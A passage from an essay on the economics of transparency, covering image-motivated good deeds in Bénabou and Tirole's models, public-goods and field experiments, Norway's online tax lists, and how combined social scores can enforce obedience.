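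A racketeer in a transparent society would risk arrest, because his demands would be visible too, but people can also exploit visibility in lawful bargaining. An employer who can see a worker's savings, debts and other job offers can estimate the lowest wage she would accept. She can look at his accounts as well, but that helps her only if she can afford to turn him down. People have some protection when others don't know the worst terms they would accept, and a rule that opened all finances would remove much of it.

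A single decision-maker who can commit to ignoring facts never does worse by having more information, but many people who each respond to what they see can. Bhaskar and Thomas's lenders, for example, could sustain lending with a coarse credit record but not with a detailed one of the same length. This is a problem for defenders who reply more generally that a fair system of rewards and punishments should never do worse with more information, because it can ignore any it doesn't need.

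*The Transparent Society* argues, more hopefully, that people who could no longer hide their own oddities would have to accept other people's. If everyone's unusual habits were public, exposing one person's would do little harm. One commenter doubted this, pointing to online mobs that already attack people in full view, often under their real names. The commenter guessed that the attackers get away with it because they are better coordinated than their targets. More visibility could make that coordination easier, because a mob could see who hadn't joined in and turn on them.

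## How publicity changes motives

Thinking badly of a cheat involves no expense, effort or risk, unlike suing, fining or confronting him, so people have no reason to leave it to somebody else. If traders care what others think of them, publicity could keep them honest without an enforcer or any threat to their future income. But publicity also makes honesty harder to interpret, because people who know others are watching may behave well only for show.

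### Adding image to the payoff

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, start from three motives for a good deed: caring about the deed itself, wanting any material reward that comes with it, and wanting others to think well of the person who does it. Observers see the deed but not the motives. In a simple yes-or-no version, a person does the deed if

v + y + xm(H − S) ≥ c.

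Here v is how much she cares about the deed, y is the reward and c is the cost. Visibility, x, depends on how many people hear about the deed and how long they remember it, and m is how much she cares about her image. H is the average v that observers expect among people who do the deed, and S is the average they expect among people who don't.

A trader whose partner cooperates gives up the temptation gain, g, by being honest. The image term then has the same effect as an expected fine. Its size depends on what observers infer, and so on how other people behave, whereas an authority sets the size of a fine.

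Suppose v is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. Then H − S is always 0.5. If the deed costs 0.8 and brings no reward, 20% of people do it in private. If xm is 0.6, concern for image adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to each person's motive, and 50% of people do it.

The outcome is less predictable if few people have a low v. Suppose the number of people at each level rises in proportion to v, the deed costs 5, and xm is 9, so people care far more about their image than about the deed. If everyone else does it, a person who refuses looks like one of the rare people with a v of zero. Joining in is worth 6 in image, which is more than the deed costs, so everybody does it. If nobody does it, refusing carries no stigma. Even the most public-spirited person would gain 3 in image and 1 in satisfaction, which is less than the cost, so nobody starts.

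Both outcomes are equilibria, so even with publicity, something must still coordinate people's expectations. Bénabou and Tirole expect this pattern for crime, where most people abstain and want to avoid looking like the few who don't. They suggest that crime could therefore vary a lot between times and places. Cheating in trade seems similar.

### Experiments with names and faces

Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, tested whether people give more when others can see who they are. Their 200 students played in groups of five for eight rounds at a time, with 20 tokens each per round. A token was worth two cents to a player who kept it, or one cent to every member if put in the pool, so g was one third. Everyone saw the group's total. The table shows the results when players were also given more information.

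| What members saw besides the total | Average share contributed | Decisions to give nothing | Decisions to give everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 39.8% | 7.3% |
| Each contribution, without photos | 26.9% | 46.3% | 9.8% |
| Photos, without individual contributions | 39.5% | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| Each contribution below the giver's photo | 48.1% | 21.9% | 20.0% |

Showing individual contributions without faces made no significant difference, much as Fehr and Gächter found in their sessions without punishment. Linking each contribution to a face raised giving by 59% over the baseline. Contributions still fell from 54% in the first round to 27% in the eighth, so concern for image slowed the usual decline but didn't prevent it.

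In another version, players could choose between a visible pool and an anonymous one with the same return. Almost nobody used the anonymous pool, and giving was the highest of any version. But players had good reason to give openly, because anyone who gave anonymously looked just like a free rider to the rest of the group. The result is therefore weak evidence that voluntary visibility works as well as the compulsory kind. When Andreoni and Petrie reported only whether each person had given 0–14 or 15–20 tokens, players tended to move up to 15. This suggests that people who care about their image respond to what is reported about them, and may give no more than they need to look good.

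*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014) found a larger effect. Yoeli and colleagues worked with a utility company that was recruiting customers for a programme to prevent blackouts, in which participants let the company turn down their air conditioning when demand was very high. In the study of 2,413 people, sign-up sheets hung in shared areas of housing developments, and residents signed up with either their name and unit number or only an anonymous code. Asking for names tripled participation, an effect more than four times as large as that of the company's earlier $25 offer. The effect of asking for names was stronger in blocks of flats than in separate houses, and among owners than renters.

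That pattern supports the idea that people were thinking of their neighbours' opinions, but it also limits what the result implies for strangers. Someone who expects to meet the same people at the mailbox for years has more to lose from a bad reputation than a seller whose customers live far away. Joining also required little sacrifice, whereas a trader may give up a large gain by being honest.

Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence from a change that reduced publicity. When Switzerland introduced postal voting, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Patricia Funk found that turnout didn't rise overall and fell in small communes. The loss of visibility is a plausible explanation, since easier voting would normally be expected to raise turnout.

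### What a public good deed reveals

People differ in how much they care about others and about their own image. When a good deed becomes more visible, the people who care most about their image increase their efforts most, so observers give everyone less credit for doing it. Bénabou and Tirole find that this loss of credit limits how much publicity encourages good deeds.

In a simple case, people choose how much to contribute, and they differ as much in their concern for image as in their good character. Let k be the share of an unusually large contribution that observers attribute to good character. Publicity of level x leads a person with an image concern of 1 to contribute xk more, and in equilibrium k = 1/(1 + (xk)²).

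| Visibility (x) | Share credited to character (k) | Extra effort (xk) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 30 | 10% | 3 |
| 1,010 | 1% | 10 |

In this model, more visibility always produces more effort, but at high levels effort grows only with the cube root of visibility. As visibility rises, a good deed also reveals less about the person who did it. This weakens the hope that a public record would help traders recognise people of good character. A seller with a hundred honest deals on public view may have been honest mainly because he knew his customers could see them. In that case, his record is a poor guide to how he'll treat a buyer when the deal isn't recorded.

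Material rewards also make motives harder to judge. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's numerical illustrations, people contribute 48 units on average without a reward, largely for their image. A reward of 5 per unit lowers the average to 41, because contributing no longer shows clearly that a person cares. Contributions don't recover until the reward reaches almost 13. Fines obscure motives too, since someone who acts honestly may only be afraid of paying one.

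They compare this prediction with an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson in which 238 people could join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. When offered about $7, only 30% of women agreed, while the men's rate rose to 37%, which was not a statistically significant change. When people could give the money to charity, the women's rate returned to 53%. The model fits these figures if women cared more about appearing generous, but the experiment didn't measure that concern directly. Ariely, Bracha and Meier conclude from their own experiments that payment is more likely to backfire when a good deed is public than when it is private.

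### When public giving goes too far

The extra effort that publicity prompts isn't always worthwhile. *Public Goods, Social Pressure, and the Choice Between Privacy and Publicity* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) compares a society in which nobody sees individual contributions with one in which everybody does. In private, each person gives the amount that suits her. In public, everyone except the least generous person gives more, to avoid being mistaken for someone less generous. Observers allow for this and still judge each person correctly, so average esteem is the same as under privacy.

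If a person gives z more than she would in private, she loses z²/2. Let B be the total benefit to society from one extra unit. Publicity is better than privacy if

B × average(z) > average(z²)/2.

Suppose generosity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and appearing one point more generous is worth 1. Publicity then makes people give 0.65 more on average, at an average cost to themselves of 0.22. Publicity is worthwhile only if B exceeds 0.35. At B = 0.2, the extra giving produces benefits of 0.13 per person, so people are worse off by 0.09 on average.

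The threshold is easier to meet in a large society if everyone can use the public good at once, because B then grows with the population. Fraud should also meet it easily in most cases, since a victim of cheating may lose much. The objection is stronger against publicising trivial conduct. Tirole (2021), in *Digital Dystopia*, likewise finds that concern for image leads to too much effort when a deed does little for others, and gives the example of people sending birthday greetings online to "friends" they hardly know.

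Publicity is clearly harmful when a useful act carries a stigma. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of treatment for substance abuse. If employers and neighbours can see who gets treatment, some people will get less of it, which harms them and everyone who would have benefited from their recovery. In their model, privacy is always better in such cases. A rule that made every transaction visible would expose payments to clinics, and probably also to debt advisers and divorce lawyers.

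The model also covers a policy that lets each person choose whether to reveal her contributions. The most generous people gain most from revealing them, but they also distort their behaviour most for each unit they add to the public good. If governments could enforce complete privacy or complete publicity at no cost, one of those policies would always be better than letting people choose. When enforcement is expensive enough, letting people choose can be better than either.

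### Tax returns on the internet

Norway provides evidence on nationwide compulsory disclosure. Before 2001, its tax lists, which show people's income, wealth and tax, were public on paper, but looking someone up usually meant a trip to a local office. In 2001 newspapers put the lists online in searchable form.

In *Taxes on the Internet*, Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen (2015) studied how putting the lists online affected business owners, who can hide income more easily than employees whose employers report their wages. The internet changed less in places where printed copies had circulated widely before 2001. By comparing these places with the rest, they found that online access raised business owners' reported income by about 3% where it made the lists much easier to consult.

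This is fairly good evidence that publicity reduces evasion, but it doesn't separate shame from other motives. An owner with a new boat and a tiny declared income might worry less about a neighbour's contempt than about the neighbour calling the tax office. Some owners may also have reported more because they wanted to look successful. Reported income rose by 3%, so disclosure left most of it unchanged.

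People could also use the lists to see where they stood relative to their neighbours. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), Ricardo Perez-Truglia used Norwegian surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer people before and after 2001, and with better and worse internet access. He found that online disclosure widened the gap in happiness between rich and poor by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Average happiness may not have fallen, since richer people may have gained what poorer people lost. But the image models omit the harm from this wider gap when they include only the honesty or generosity that publicity produces.

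In 2014 Norway began telling people who had looked up their tax records, and the number of searches fell by about 90%. Much of the earlier searching was presumably done out of curiosity that people didn't want to admit to. The change protected people from prying neighbours, but it may also have made tax evaders less worried that anyone would check.

### What a watched society stops learning

Publicity can also hide what people value. Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, model a government that uses citizens' contributions to a public good to learn how much the good is worth and decide what to spend on it. Publicity costs the government nothing, and the government may be entirely well-meaning. But because it doesn't know exactly how much people currently care about their image, it can't tell exactly how much of their public contributions reflects the value of the good.

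In a simplified version of the model, the average contribution equals the value of the good plus visibility times the importance of image. If the average is 5 and visibility is zero, the value of the good is 5. If visibility is 1, the value of the good might be 4 and the importance of image 1, or they might be 2 and 3. A government that misjudges the value of the good will spend too much or too little on it.

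If the government is equally unsure about both quantities, it should give contributions half the weight in its estimate when visibility is 1, but only a tenth when visibility is 3, and rely on its other information for the rest.

Publicity also makes contributions rise and fall with how much people care about their image, even when the need for the good hasn't changed. If the government knew the strength of this concern exactly, it could set visibility at the level that best corrected free riding. If the strength typically varies by half its average, the best visibility falls to 80% of that level, and the loss of information lowers it further. Ali and Bénabou's model therefore supports some privacy, but not complete secrecy, because it assumes that people would contribute too little in private.

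Ali and Bénabou find that privacy should generally be greater in a society whose values are changing quickly. In many places, divorce and homosexuality went from heavily stigmatized to broadly accepted, while domestic violence became less accepted. If fear of stigma makes everyone follow an old norm, lawmakers may mistake obedience for support. Boyd and Richerson find that punishment can sustain any custom, useful or harmful. Strict publicity may therefore both enforce a harmful custom and hide that most people would like to drop it.

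A government could ask people what they think instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Ali and Bénabou reply that polls cost money, and that people may answer strategically or conceal embarrassing opinions. Anonymous surveys and secret ballots would reduce concealment, so a society that published transactions but kept votes secret would lose less information than one that exposed everything. The argument concerns what citizens know about each other, so it gives little reason to oppose confidential audits.

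### Scores that combine honesty with obedience

A social score combines many acts into a single rating, and whoever designs it decides which acts count. Tirole shows how a government could use this power to suppress dissent. The government publishes a blacklist of people who have cheated others or disobeyed it, without saying which each person did. Strangers care only about honesty but must judge it from the list, so honest people have to obey the government to keep a good reputation.

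A simplified example shows how strong the pressure can be. Suppose half the population is always honest and the other half never is. Being known as honest is worth 4, and obedience costs each person between 0 and 5, with every cost equally common. If the government published honesty and obedience separately, nobody would obey for the sake of reputation. If it published a single blacklist covering both dishonesty and disobedience, 55% of honest people would obey. The other 45% would join the cheats on the list, which would make being listed less shameful. If the cost of obedience ranged up to 8, only 29% of honest people would obey, partly because more honest dissenters on the list would make being listed weaker evidence of dishonesty.

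The scheme works best in a society of strangers, because friends and neighbours who know from experience that someone is honest can ignore the list. The government also has to keep out private ratings, which would report honesty alone because that is what customers want to know. It must also tell people how it calculates the score while hiding the separate parts.

This gives defenders of transparency a good reply to Tirole, since publishing each person's dealings would let strangers judge honesty for themselves. It also shows a danger in publishing verdicts instead of evidence, even though verdicts help people agree on who cheated. But openness wouldn't stop a government from attaching material penalties to the score, such as a ban on buying certain services, and these would hurt dissenters even if strangers thought well of them.

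A government can go further by lowering the scores of people who associate with dissenters. Citizens who want to protect their own ratings then avoid blacklisted friends and relatives. In Tirole's model, some people obey only because they fear this isolation. He compares the effect to East Germany, where surveillance led people to cut valuable ties. When dissent is common, isolation is less effective, because dissenters have more people to turn to and those who shun them give up more. The same society can therefore settle into either widespread obedience or widespread dissent.

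Companies can combine information in the same way. Tirole notes that Booking.com's default ranking of hotels took into account whether each hotel paid its commission on time, which matters more to Booking.com than to guests. He also describes how a platform could reward politicians for favours by choosing which facts about them to publish.

China's social credit system is the usual example of scoring by a state, but accounts of it often mix plans with practice. Ali and Bénabou described it in 2020 as a scheme to rate most of the behaviour of every citizen, company and public body. Tirole, more cautiously, warned that the terms were still changing and that local pilots might differ from whatever followed. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the *Made in China Journal*, describes some Western coverage as hyperbolic. By 2025 China had company ratings, blacklists and various city schemes,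 but no single national score for citizens.

Tirole's mechanism can work through a local blacklist, without a national score. Some pilots displayed the names of blacklisted people on large screens in the street. Tirole also quotes the legal scholar Xin Dai, who saw the schemes in Suining and Qingzhen as a sign that authorities might use bad ratings to discourage online complaints, petitions and protests. These examples show that officials have tried to combine different kinds of conduct in one rating, but they don't show how many people obeyed as a result or whether strangers trusted each other more.
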